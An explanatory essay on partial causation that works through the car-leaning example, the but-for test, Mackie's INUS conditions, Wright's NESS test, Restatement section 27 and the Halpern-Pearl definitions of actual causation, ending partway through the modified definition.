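# Partial causes: how an event can contribute to an outcome without being necessary or sufficient for it

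## Necessary, sufficient or neither: the basic ideas

An event can seem to help bring about an outcome even though the outcome would have happened without it and the event could not have produced the outcome alone. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such an event counts as a cause. A simple example comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US injury law, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009). Three people, Able, Baker and Charlie, carelessly and independently lean on a parked car at the same moment, at a scenic overlook on the edge of a mountain. None pushes hard enough to move the car past a low curbstone alone, but any two together would. The car rolls over the edge.

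The car would still have gone over if any one of the three had not leaned on it, and none of them could have moved it alone. If those two facts were enough to clear one person, they would clear everybody, even though the car went over only because people leaned on it. The Restatement concludes that each of the three is a factual cause of the loss. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, objects to the reasoning behind that conclusion and would rather ask whether the three acted in concert, in which case a court can treat them as a unit.

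### The but-for test

The disagreement concerns actual causation, the relation between one particular event and one particular outcome that did occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* expresses such claims in the form "event c caused event e". Nobody doubts the general claim that pushing a car tends to make it roll, but whether Able's push caused this car to fall is a question of actual causation.

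The but-for test is the usual way to decide whether an event caused an outcome. It counts the event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers also call this the *sine qua non* test, and it is also known as strong necessity. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* makes it the ordinary standard of factual causation, with a supplement for harms that have several sufficient causes.

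Robertson breaks the but-for test into steps. A court identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines the defendant taking just enough care with nothing else changed, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court imagines the same street and the same pedestrian with the car at a safe speed. If the driver could not have stopped in time even at that speed, the speeding was not a cause.

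Able's push fails the test, because if Able had stood back while Baker and Charlie leaned as before, the car would still have gone over. Baker's and Charlie's pushes fail for the same reason. But if Able and Baker had both stood back, the car would have stayed where it was, since Charlie cannot move it alone. Every pair of pushes therefore made a difference to the outcome even though no single push did, which is a difficulty for a test that considers one push at a time.

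There are good reasons to hesitate before giving up the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* attributes the test's appeal to people's interest in whether an act made a difference, both when they explain events and when they assign responsibility. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, regards it as the minimum link between a person and a harm. Weigand worries that under looser standards, conduct could count as a cause when it is neither a but-for cause nor a sufficient one, as is true of Able's conduct. By contrast, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) says that people often want to call a factor an actual cause even though it fails the test, and that philosophers have developed various other analyses for this reason.

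### Enough, given what?

Sufficiency takes more care to define, because nothing is enough entirely by itself. Robertson gives the example of a driver who wonders whether there is enough fuel to reach the next gas station, taking the engine and the road for granted. The Tenth Circuit made a similar point about collisions: even when a defendant drives straight into the plaintiff's car, the injury would not have happened if the plaintiff had not driven to that spot. So a contribution is *sufficient alone* when it is enough to produce the outcome under normal background conditions, without any of the other contributors. For the car at the curbstone, those conditions include the drop beyond it and the fact that nobody was holding the car back.

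What counts as background depends partly on the question. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls the background the causal field and gives the example of a man with skin cancer. If the question is why he has the disease now and did not have it before, a dose of radiation may be the answer. If the question is why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, the radiation is part of the field and the answer must be something else, perhaps his constitution. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether something is treated as part of the field or as a condition, though it cannot be both at once.

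That restriction matters for the car. If we treat Baker's push as a background condition, one more push is enough, so Able's and Charlie's pushes each become sufficient alone. The physical facts are the same, but the structure of the case is different because Baker's push no longer counts as a contributor. Since the three pushes are alike and simultaneous, there is no good reason to treat Baker's differently, so all three should count as contributors.

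The Tenth Circuit added that a contribution is sufficient only if it would have produced the outcome; it is not enough that it could have. Many substances could cause a given cancer, but a patient does not have a legal claim over every such substance he or she ever encountered.

### Four combinations and a threshold rule

A contribution can be necessary for an outcome, sufficient on its own, both, or neither. In the table below, the example of two merging campfires comes from the Restatement. The wet forest example comes from Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an introduction to a mathematical treatment of causation.

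| Contribution | Necessary? | Sufficient alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A neglected campfire that burns down a lodge, with no other fire nearby | Yes | Yes |
| A dropped match in a forest so wet that a fire takes both a match and a lightning strike | Yes | No |
| One of two neglected campfires that merge and burn down a lodge, when either would have done so | No | Yes |
| Able's push on the car | No | No |

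Courts encounter the combination in the last row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Anglo-American law, they impose liability in "mixed cases", where any two of three or more factors were enough for the harm. They are less consistent about a small factor that operates alongside a big one that was sufficient alone. The small factor is also neither necessary nor sufficient, but it differs from Able's push because the big factor needed no help, while either of the other leaners would have fallen short alone.

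The car is an example of a threshold case, in which people make n equal contributions and k of them are enough for the outcome. Since the outcome occurs, n is at least k. Removing one contribution leaves n − 1, which is less than k only if n equals k, so each contribution is necessary only if there is no surplus. Each is sufficient alone only if k is 1. When k is strictly between 1 and n, each contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient.

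The car, with n = 3 and k = 2, is the smallest case of this kind. With only two contributors, k is 1 or 2, so each contribution is either sufficient alone or necessary. Halpern discusses a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Six votes make a majority, so n is 11 and k is 6, and no vote is necessary or sufficient alone. Had the result been 6–5, n would have equaled k, and each vote for the winner would have been pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Robertson discusses a New York case in which twenty-six mill owners polluted a creek, and supposes that pollution from any twenty of them would have ruined it. On that supposition, six of the polluters were surplus, though nobody could identify which six.

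The rule assumes equal contributions, but the two questions behind it also apply to unequal ones. In a variant that Robertson discusses, eight people lean on the car. Seven of them each supply 33 percent of the force needed to move it, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1 percent. Without Harriet, 231 percent of the required force remains, and without one of the others, 199 percent. So none of the eight is necessary, and none is close to sufficient alone. Robertson thinks it very plain that Harriet should escape liability. If so, the grounds cannot be necessity and sufficiency alone, because neither distinguishes her from the other seven.

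### Mackie's short circuit

Most ordinary causes are, in one sense, neither necessary nor sufficient, and Mackie built a theory on that observation. Suppose a house catches fire and experts conclude that an electrical short circuit caused it. They know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's analysis, they mean that the short circuit completed a group of conditions that was sufficient for a fire. Other groups of conditions could also have caused a fire, but the rest of this group would not have done so without the short circuit.

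Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. This is the wording Strevens gives for Mackie's 1974 theory in *Mackie Remixed* (2007). In his 1965 article, Mackie used "necessary" instead of "non-redundant", though he already explained there why "non-redundant" is more accurate. A part is non-redundant if the rest of the condition is not sufficient without it. It may still be replaceable, since some other event might have completed the condition just as well.

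In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. If P is the fire and A is the short circuit, then X is the presence of flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and Y covers every other way the house could have caught fire. The experts do not need a complete list of what X and Y contain, which nobody could give.

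For A to have caused P on a particular occasion, Mackie normally requires three further things: A occurred, the conditions in X were present, and no sufficient condition that lacks A was present. The experts establish the third by ruling out the oil stove.

In the car example, given the background, there are three minimal sufficient conditions for the fall: Able with Baker, Able with Charlie, and Baker with Charlie. Able's push is a non-redundant part of both pairs that include it, so it is an INUS condition of the fall. But Baker and Charlie both pushed, and their pushes were sufficient without Able's. Able's push therefore fails the requirement that no sufficient condition lacking it be present, which the short circuit met despite the oil stove. Baker's and Charlie's pushes fail it for the same reason.

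Overlapping sufficient conditions do not always have this effect. Mackie describes a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, gets hurt. He cannot bat, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have lost the match, but the injury caused both, so it was necessary for the defeat. Each leaner, by contrast, belongs to only two of the three sufficient pairs, so none is necessary.

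Mackie knew that the analysis identifies no cause in some cases with more than one sufficient condition. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same instant, for example, neither meets the requirements. Mackie thought this fit ordinary speech well, since people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and he considered everyone free to add a rule that counts both. He may be right about how people talk, but the car's owner still has no answer. The later NESS test counts any necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions as a cause, even if another sufficient set was also present.

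### Two senses of "neither"

The short circuit and Able's push are both neither necessary nor sufficient, but in different senses. Short circuits, as a kind of event, are neither necessary nor sufficient for house fires. This particular short circuit, however, was necessary, because this house had no overturned stove or other source of fire at hand and would not have burned without it. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* sets out the definition in Mackie's 1974 book. One event is necessary in the circumstances for another if the two are distinct, both occur, and the second would not have occurred in those circumstances without the first.

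The short circuit meets this definition and so passes the but-for test. Able's push does not, because the circumstances include Baker and Charlie leaning on the same car. Able's push was not sufficient either, unless one counts another leaner's push among the circumstances. The puzzle about partial causes concerns this second, stronger sense, in which a contribution is not necessary even in the circumstances and not sufficient alone. Mackie's point about ordinary causes does not establish that Able's push was a cause, because it shows only that a cause need not be necessary in general.

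### One equation for the car

Mackie's approach belongs to a family of theories that explain causation through regularities in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), these theories have been used less and less since 1973, when the philosopher David Lewis proposed an analysis in terms of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had things been different. Some philosophers, including Andreas and Günther, still develop the older approach. But the most popular way to connect causes with counterfactuals is now the causal model, which originated in the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, according to the encyclopedia's *Causal Models*.

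A causal model consists of variables together with equations for how each depends on the others. For the car, let A, B and C stand for the three people, with the value 1 for someone who leans and 0 for someone who does not. Let R be 1 if the car rolls over the edge and 0 if it stays. One equation is enough:

R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and R = 0 otherwise.

In the model, asking whether Able's push caused the fall means asking whether A = 1 is a cause of R = 1. The reasons each person chose to lean are outside the model. Halpern calls such outside factors exogenous variables, and calls the variables whose values they ultimately determine, such as A and R, endogenous. That day, the outside factors set A, B and C to 1, so their sum was 3 and R was 1.

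The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, with the right-hand side fixing the value on the left. Setting a variable by hand means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. If M is the model, then M with A ← 0 is the model in which Able stays off the car. B and C keep the value 1, the sum is 2, and R is still 1. This calculation is the but-for test, and Able's push fails it. If B is also set to 0, the sum drops to 1 and R to 0. If R is instead set to 0 in the original model, as if someone had chained the car to a post, A, B and C all stay at 1, because stopping the car does not make anybody step back. Halpern suggests that the asymmetry of causation arguably comes from this one-way dependence.

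Halpern's own examples are forest fires. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, the variable for the fire equals the larger of the two values, max(L, MD). If both are needed, it equals the smaller, min(L, MD). These are the extreme cases of the threshold rule, k = 1 and k = n, and the equation for the car falls between them.

Halpern argues that defining causes with equations that already describe causal influence is not circular, because the equations describe only the effects of interventions, on which people usually agree. Everyone accepts that the car still rolls if Able doesn't push, and stays put if neither Able nor Baker does. People disagree about which pattern of such results makes Able's push (A = 1) a cause. Some definitions allow contingencies, which are imagined changes to other variables during the test. If B is set to 0, so that Baker doesn't push,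 the car rolls only if Able pushes. The choice of variables also matters. Halpern points out that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody could use it to conclude that smoking caused a patient's lung cancer.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and preemption as the two archetypal problem cases for the but-for test. In overdetermination, more contributions operate than the outcome needs, and all have the same standing, as the three pushes do. In preemption, one process produces the outcome, while a backup that would have produced it is cut off or arrives too late.

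## Seven polluters: the test of necessary elements in sufficient sets

The law professor Richard Wright devised a test under which each of the three people leaning on the car is a cause of its fall. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) called it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and applied it to a pollution case. This is a threshold case with n = 7 and k = 5: seven defendants each discharge one unit of pollution, and five units are necessary and sufficient for the plaintiff's injury. Removing any one defendant's unit would not have prevented the injury, and one unit alone would have harmed nobody.

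Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. For polluter 1, one such set contains its discharge, those of any four others, say polluters 2 to 5, and background conditions such as the plaintiff's being downstream. All of these conditions actually occurred, and together they were sufficient, because five units are enough for the injury. Without polluter 1, the set has only four units, which is too few, so polluter 1 is necessary to the set's sufficiency and is therefore a cause. Polluters 6 and 7 were discharging too, but their two units do not stop the other five from being enough.

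Polluter 1 passes the test if it is necessary to at least one sufficient set. If we group it with five others, the set contains six units and is still sufficient without polluter 1, but this does not change the result.

There are 21 ways to choose five polluters out of seven, so there are 21 minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that would no longer be sufficient if they lost any member. Polluter 1 belongs to 15 of them, since there are 15 ways to choose the other four members from the remaining six polluters. In a threshold case with n contributors and threshold k, there are C(n, k) minimal sets, the number of ways to choose k things from n, and each contributor belongs to C(n − 1, k − 1) of them. For the car, that gives three pairs, with each person in two. For the twenty-six mill owners, if twenty were enough to ruin the creek, there are 230,230 sets, and each owner belongs to 177,100.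 A contributor is a cause if it belongs to at least one such set, so there is no need to list them all.

The same reasoning applies to votes. Wikisum's *Wright*, a set of anonymous graduate-school notes on the 1985 article, gives the example of a candidate who needs 51 of 100 votes and receives 70. Each of the 70 voters belongs to a group of 51 that is just large enough to elect the candidate and so needs every member.

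The mill owners were real defendants in the New York case *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904). The judge called each owner's discharge "merely nominal" but held all of them liable for the stench that made the plaintiff's property useless: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) agrees with the outcome and uses the NESS test to explain it. Some number of discharges, N, more than one and fewer than twenty-six, was necessary and sufficient for the injury. Each discharge was necessary for the sufficiency of a set that also contained N − 1 of the others, and the surplus discharges reinforced that set. On this account, the judge was right that all of the defendants caused the injury, and this is true of each owner individually as well as of the group.

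### From Mill to Wright

Wright traces the test to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody directly perceives a causal force passing from one event to another. On Hume's view, as Wright presents it, people judge that one event caused another because they believe the two fit a general law learned from observation and experiment. Such a law lists conditions that are together sufficient for a result. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill added that several different sets of conditions may each be sufficient for the same result, even on a single occasion. The test needs this addition to allow for the 21 sufficient sets in the pollution case.

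In 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought these ideas into law in their book *Causation in the Law*. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes their test as largely identical to Wright's, and also credits Mackie, whose INUS conditions are closely related to NESS conditions. But according to Wright, Hart and Honoré assumed that a cause had to be either necessary for the outcome or independently sufficient for it. Under that assumption, each of two merging fires counts as a cause, but none of the seven polluters does.

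Hart and Honoré also restricted the test. They did not apply it when someone merely gave another person a reason or an opportunity to act. In their first edition, they also denied that speeding was a cause of an accident if its only effect was to put the driver at the scene at that moment, but they gave up this restriction after Mackie criticized it. Wright removed all these restrictions because he thought they mixed a question of fact, whether something contributed to an injury, with the question of who should answer for it.

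### Necessary for what?

The but-for test requires strong necessity, which means that the condition is necessary for the outcome itself, while the NESS test requires only weak necessity, which means that the condition is necessary for the sufficiency of some set. Polluter 1 is weakly necessary because it belongs to 15 minimal sufficient sets. It is not strongly necessary because any of the other six minimal sufficient sets could have produced the injury without it.

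The two tests agree when there is only one sufficient set, or when every sufficient set needs the same condition. If only five of the defendants had polluted, there would have been one minimal sufficient set, and each of the five would have been a but-for cause. Wright therefore treats the but-for test as a special case of his own. A condition that passes the but-for test is reliably a cause, but one that fails it may still be a cause.

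Weak necessity still excludes irrelevant facts. Wright imagines that the person who carelessly started a fire had a pink ribbon in her hair. The ribbon fails the test because a sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. If every member of a sufficient set counted as a cause, the ribbon would be one, since adding it to a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient.

Jane Stapleton, another scholar of tort law, the law of civil injuries, proposed a way to reach similar results while keeping the language of "but for". In her "targeted but-for" test, we imagine removing other factors one at a time until removing the factor in question would make a difference. For polluter 1, we first remove polluters 6 and 7. Five units remain, so the injury still happens. If we then remove polluter 1, it does not. Wright had hoped for a simple method like this but decided that it depended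 too much on choosing the right factors to remove, in the right order. He also objected that it gives priority to necessity, which his own test uses only to keep unneeded members out of sufficient sets. In a simple threshold case, the two tests give the same result, because removing the two surplus polluters leaves the kind of set that Wright would have chosen.

### Causal sets in the courts

The American Law Institute adopted part of this approach in section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which supplements the but-for test. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each one counts as a factual cause. This rule covers two merging campfires, because either fire would have been a but-for cause without the other. But it does not cover the seven polluters, because one polluter's unit would harm nobody without the other six.

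Comment f to section 27 extends the rule to them using causal sets. A causal set is a group of conditions that were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough if any one of them were missing. Under the comment, a person's conduct can be a factual cause if it was a necessary part of a causal set, even if it was not enough alone and other conduct made it unnecessary for the harm. The example of Able, Baker and Charlie comes from this comment and uses Wright's reasoning, with pushes in place of pollution.

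Weigand objects to this step, arguing that courts already find causation too easily by asking whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm, and that causal sets add to the danger by allowing liability for conduct that was neither a but-for cause nor a sufficient one. Comment f does allow this, but whether that is a problem depends on whether such conduct can be a cause. Weigand relies on the idea that people should answer only for harm that would not have occurred without them. Applied to each of the seven polluters separately, that principle implies that nobody caused the plaintiff's injury. Weigand suggests that courts could handle the awkward cases through notions of "concerted or concurrent activity", and that any looser standard needs rigorous and principled limits. Concerted activity does not cover the seven polluters if they never dealt with one another. Concurrent activity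 might, but a court would then have to decide which concurrent acts count, and comment f provides one way to do so.

Weigand later represented the defendants in the most prominent Massachusetts case on the subject. Laura Doull died after a nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. The judge told the jury to apply the but-for test, and they found that the failure was negligent but did not cause her death. Her family argued that the judge should have asked the jury whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor, because the case involved several possible causes. Kafker (2021) rejected this argument for the state's highest court in *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another*. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so the presence of several causes is not in itself a reason to drop the test. The court gave up the "substantial factor" wording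 in most negligence cases because it could lead jurors to demand too much of a cause or to skip the question of causation.

The court made an exception for harms with multiple sufficient causes, where it followed section 27. In such a case, the judge should describe the two merging campfires to the jury and explain that the requirement of factual causation is met when competing causes were operating at the time and each was "sufficient without the other". That explanation does not fit the seven polluters, because none of them was sufficient without others. Kafker wrote in a footnote that causal sets are an optional aid to thinking about cases with several causes, and that a defendant would still be a factual cause only if the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's actions. The footnote cites comment f, but a court that took the footnote literally would find that Able, Baker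 and Charlie were not causes, although they are causes under the comment. So Massachusetts adopted section 27 for the merging fires but did not clearly adopt it for causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient.

An actual pollution case might still be decided differently in Massachusetts. The court kept the substantial-factor test, for the time being, in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, where plaintiffs often cannot prove which exposures were necessary for an illness. Wright's example poses a different problem, since we know that none of the seven discharges was necessary for the harm, but the same looser test could cover both kinds of case.

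Two of the five justices, Lowy and Gaziano, agreed with the result but wanted to keep the substantial-factor test for cases with multiple causes. Lowy wrote for both. He thought that jurors reason better about what a defendant did than about a series of hypothetical scenarios, and he counted four different standards in the majority's supposedly simpler scheme. Kafker noted that Iowa's supreme court had already replaced the substantial-factor test with the Restatement's approach and had called section 27 a "straightforward rule".

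Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly accept it once they learn of it. The Massachusetts decision suggests that courts are accepting it more slowly, at least in the cases that most need the test. The test's complexity may be part of the reason. Wright conceded in 2001 that nobody should expect jurors to apply it in full, and he drafted a simpler rule for them. Under that rule, an act contributed to an injury if it was necessary for the injury, independently sufficient for it, or "a causally relevant part, no matter how minimal," of a completed story of how the injury came about. The polluters qualify under the third condition, but its wording gives little help to a juror who doesn't already know what makes something causally relevant.

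### What does "sufficient" mean?

The test depends on the notion of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, admire the test but argue that this notion is unclear and that clarifying it leads to problems. They distinguish five senses in which one thing can be sufficient for another. Three are matters of logic, meaning or pure reason, as when being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. Nobody can work out by reason alone that five units of pollution will injure the plaintiff, so the relevant sense must be one of the other two, which they call lawful and causal sufficiency.

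A condition is *lawfully* sufficient for an outcome if the condition and the laws of nature together logically imply the outcome, though neither does so alone. This definition does not mention causes, which is an advantage in a theory of causation, but it admits conditions that are not causes. Given the angle of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow implies the height of the pole, but the shadow does not cause the pole to be that tall. The polluters' case has the same problem. Suppose a reliable gauge in the water shows five units or more. The reading, the laws of nature and the plaintiff's position downstream may together imply the injury, and may not imply it without the reading. The reading would then pass the test even though it did not cause the injury.

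To exclude the gauge, we can require *causal* sufficiency, meaning the set must be enough to bring the outcome about. But then the definition of "cause" contains the idea of causing. Fumerton and Kress conclude that Wright is "caught between a rock and a hard place": his test either uses lawful sufficiency and counts some non-causes as causes, including some unused backups, or uses causal sufficiency and risks being circular.

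Wright saw their argument before publication and answered it in his own 2001 article. He wrote that he had always meant causal sufficiency, which he explained as the complete *instantiation* of a causal law. A law is completely instantiated when every condition in its "if" part, and the result in its "then" part, actually existed on the occasion. Causal laws also have a direction. The discharges belong in the "if" part of a law about injuries from pollution, but the gauge reading does not, however well it predicts the injury.

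This reply deals with the gauge but does not fully answer the charge of circularity, because it does not explain what makes a law causal, or why the discharges belong in the law's "if" part and the gauge reading does not. Fumerton and Kress argue that a follower of Hume must explain this in terms of regularities alone, and they know of no philosopher who has done so. The unexplained distinction between causal and other regularities is a serious gap for regularity theories, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat causation as nothing more than the instantiation of a regularity.

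The gap matters much less to a court. A judge who knows that five units of this pollutant cause this kind of injury already has general causal knowledge about pollution. People who share that knowledge still disagree about whether polluter 1 was a cause of this plaintiff's injury, and a judge can use the NESS test to answer that question. Fumerton and Kress accept that an account based on causal sufficiency could still be valuable for separating the factual part of causal judgments from the moral part, but they deny that it could explain what causation is.

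Some philosophers, including Michael Moore, reject any reliance on general laws. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too much on intuition, mainly his own.

Fumerton and Kress raise two smaller difficulties, one of which is a logical trick. Let N be a state of affairs sufficient for a fire, and let B be the fact that someone was wearing a blue shirt. "Not-B or N" is not sufficient for the fire, since it could be true just because nobody wore a blue shirt. Adding B rules that out and leaves N. So "B, and either not-B or N" is a sufficient condition that needs B, and under the test the shirt becomes a cause of the fire. They would exclude conditions that contain another sufficient condition, as "not-B or N" contains N. Wright reworded his test in 2001 to deal with technical objections from them. A cause must now be necessary *for the sufficiency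 of* the set, not merely a necessary element of it.

The other difficulty concerns chance. Suppose someone plants a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, and the bomb happens to explode after five minutes. If the decay is truly random, no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, even though it passes the but-for test. The polluters' case avoids this problem only because, by stipulation, five units are always enough.

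### A teaspoon in a flood

Because the seven polluters contribute equally, it is hard to clear one without clearing them all. Wright's test also covers unequal contributions. In the 2001 article, he keeps the total at 26 discharges but divides them between two defendants. Suppose that 15 discharges are enough for the injury, and that one defendant makes 15 and the other 11. The larger polluter is sufficient alone, while the smaller is neither necessary nor sufficient and has no third polluter to combine with.

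Wright still counts the smaller polluter as a cause. The sufficient set contains its 11 discharges and only four of the larger polluter's 15, and those four would not be enough without the 11. Wright argues that the set can include only four because anyone who made 15 discharges made *at least* four, so the set describes part of what actually happened.

In the car example, Harriet supplies 1 percent of the force needed and seven others supply 33 percent each. Three of the larger pushes come to 99 percent, so they are sufficient with Harriet's push but not without it. There are 70 minimal sufficient sets of whole pushes. Harriet belongs to 35 of them, and so does each of the others, even though each of them pushed 33 times as hard. If Harriet had supplied only half of 1 percent, her push would not have been necessary to any sufficient set of whole pushes, since three others would still fall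 short with her help and four would be enough without it. But Wright's method allows us to count only part of somebody's push, so we can combine Harriet's half percent with 99.5 percent from the others, and she is a cause again. By the same method, any push in the right direction, however weak, would be a cause of the fall.

The same problem arises if someone adds a teaspoon of water to a flood that already has more than enough water to destroy a house. By Wright's reasoning, the teaspoon was a cause of the destruction, because it belongs to a sufficient set with so little of the other water that the set would not be sufficient without the teaspoon. The rule that Wright drafted for jurors has the same result, since it counts even a minimal contribution as a cause, and he treats the extent of anyone's legal responsibility as a separate question. A critic might reject the test because this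 result seems absurd. A defender can reply that if a teaspoon of water could never be a cause, the destruction caused by a flood made up entirely of teaspoons would have no cause.

The reply is convincing for a flood that thousands of people made one teaspoon at a time. That is the polluters' case with larger numbers, and any grounds for clearing one person would clear everybody. The reply is less decisive when one person empties a teaspoon into a river that has already burst its banks. A critic can then say that the river destroyed the house and the teaspoon did not, without leaving the destruction unexplained. But the water in the teaspoon does the same thing in both floods, mixing with the rest and adding slightly to its depth and force. The critic must therefore hold that whether it was a cause depends on whether the rest of the water arrived in spoonfuls or all at once.

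If Wright's account is correct, any given harm has a very large number of causes. Fumerton and Kress reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. When a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the collision also required that nobody, including Bill Gates, was supervising him closely. The fact that a given person was not supervising him is a necessary element of the sufficient set, just as the switchman's failure is. Fumerton and Kress do not think this should worry lawyers much, because courts consider only wrongful conduct and use a separate doctrine, proximate or legal cause, to decide which causes of a harm are grounds for liability.

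Causation and liability can also be separated in the teaspoon case. Section 36 of the Restatement allows courts to excuse a person whose contribution to a causal set was trivial, and Kafker likewise treated triviality as a matter of legal causation. In *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*, a message to a discussion list for law professors, Wright (2011) thought that courts had used the older phrases "material contribution" and "substantial factor" to mean a causal contribution that need not pass the but-for test but is more than negligible in a legal sense. Robertson, who finds it plain that Harriet should not be liable, could accept that she was a cause of the fall and still reach the same verdict.

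## A vote of eleven to none: necessity under imagined changes

Wright's test places each contributor in a set of conditions that actually occurred. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result by applying the but-for test under imagined changes. On their account, an event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it once we change some other facts or hold them fixed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply this idea to the election in which Mr. B beats Mr. G by eleven votes to none. No single vote was necessary or sufficient for the victory, so people might call its cause "diffuse". But if five of Mr. B's supporters had voted for Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr. B would have been pivotal.

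With no limit on the imagined changes, almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl set limits in 2001 and tightened them in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced them with a simpler and stricter rule. The three versions, known as the original, updated and modified definitions, differ on whether a single vote for Mr. B was a cause.

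### The original definition

Halpern models the election with twelve variables, one for each vote and one for the result. Let V1 to V11 be 1 for a vote for Mr. B and 0 for a vote for Mr. G, and let O be 1 if Mr. B wins:

O = 1 if V1 + … + V11 ≥ 6, and O = 0 otherwise.

In the definitions, M is the causal model and u is the context, meaning the outside factors that led all eleven people to vote as they did. X = x is the suspected cause, which may be one event or a group of events, φ is the outcome, and ¬φ is its absence. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model, given the context. Square brackets contain an intervention, so the but-for test is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ, which means that the outcome would be absent if we set X to some other value x′.

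Under all three definitions, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** The outcome depends on X in a specified way, which differs between the definitions.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is a minimality condition that removes irrelevant additions from a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

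To meet AC2 in the original definition, we must be able to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, and find values x′ and w that satisfy two clauses. W contains the variables that we set to w, and Z contains the rest, including X and the variables through which X affects the outcome.

Clause (a) is the but-for test under a contingency:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

To test voter 1, we put votes 2 to 6 in W and switch them to Mr. G. If voter 1 also votes for Mr. G, Mr. B has only five votes and loses, so the clause holds.

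Clause (a) is too easy to meet by itself. Suppose that a bystander sneezed during the vote. If we switch six votes to Mr. G and take away the sneeze, Mr. B loses, but only because six switched votes are enough to defeat him anyway. Clause (b) excludes the sneeze by requiring the outcome to return when we restore the event and keep the other changes:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z\* stands for their actual values.

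Restoring voter 1's vote while the other five stay switched gives Mr. B six votes and the victory, whereas restoring the sneeze does not help him.

Clause (b) also requires that the outcome still occur if we return any of the other variables in Z to their actual values. This makes no difference here, because votes 7 to 11 never changed, but it matters when a backup process arrives too late. Voter 1's vote therefore meets every condition, as does each of the other ten, so Mr. B's victory has eleven causes under the original definition.

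### A gun that nobody fired

The definition was updated in response to an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A loads a gun for B, who does not shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The prisoner would die if A loaded and B shot, or if C shot. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death even though nobody fired the gun he loaded. This is because we can imagine that B shot and C did not, in which case the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun.

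The updated definition has a stronger clause (b):

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z.

The outcome must now still occur if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we take away C's shot without adding B's, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is not a cause. The votes for Mr. B pass this stricter test. We switched five of them, and if we switch fewer, he wins by a larger margin.

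Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that under the updated definition a cause can consist of more than one event, which Halpern and Pearl had thought impossible.

### Freezing what actually happened

Under the modified definition, we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. AC2 becomes a single clause:

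(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, for some set of variables W with actual values w\*, and some x′.

There is no clause (b) because it would hold automatically. If we restore X to its actual value and keep the variables in W at theirs, we are back in the actual situation, where the outcome occurred.

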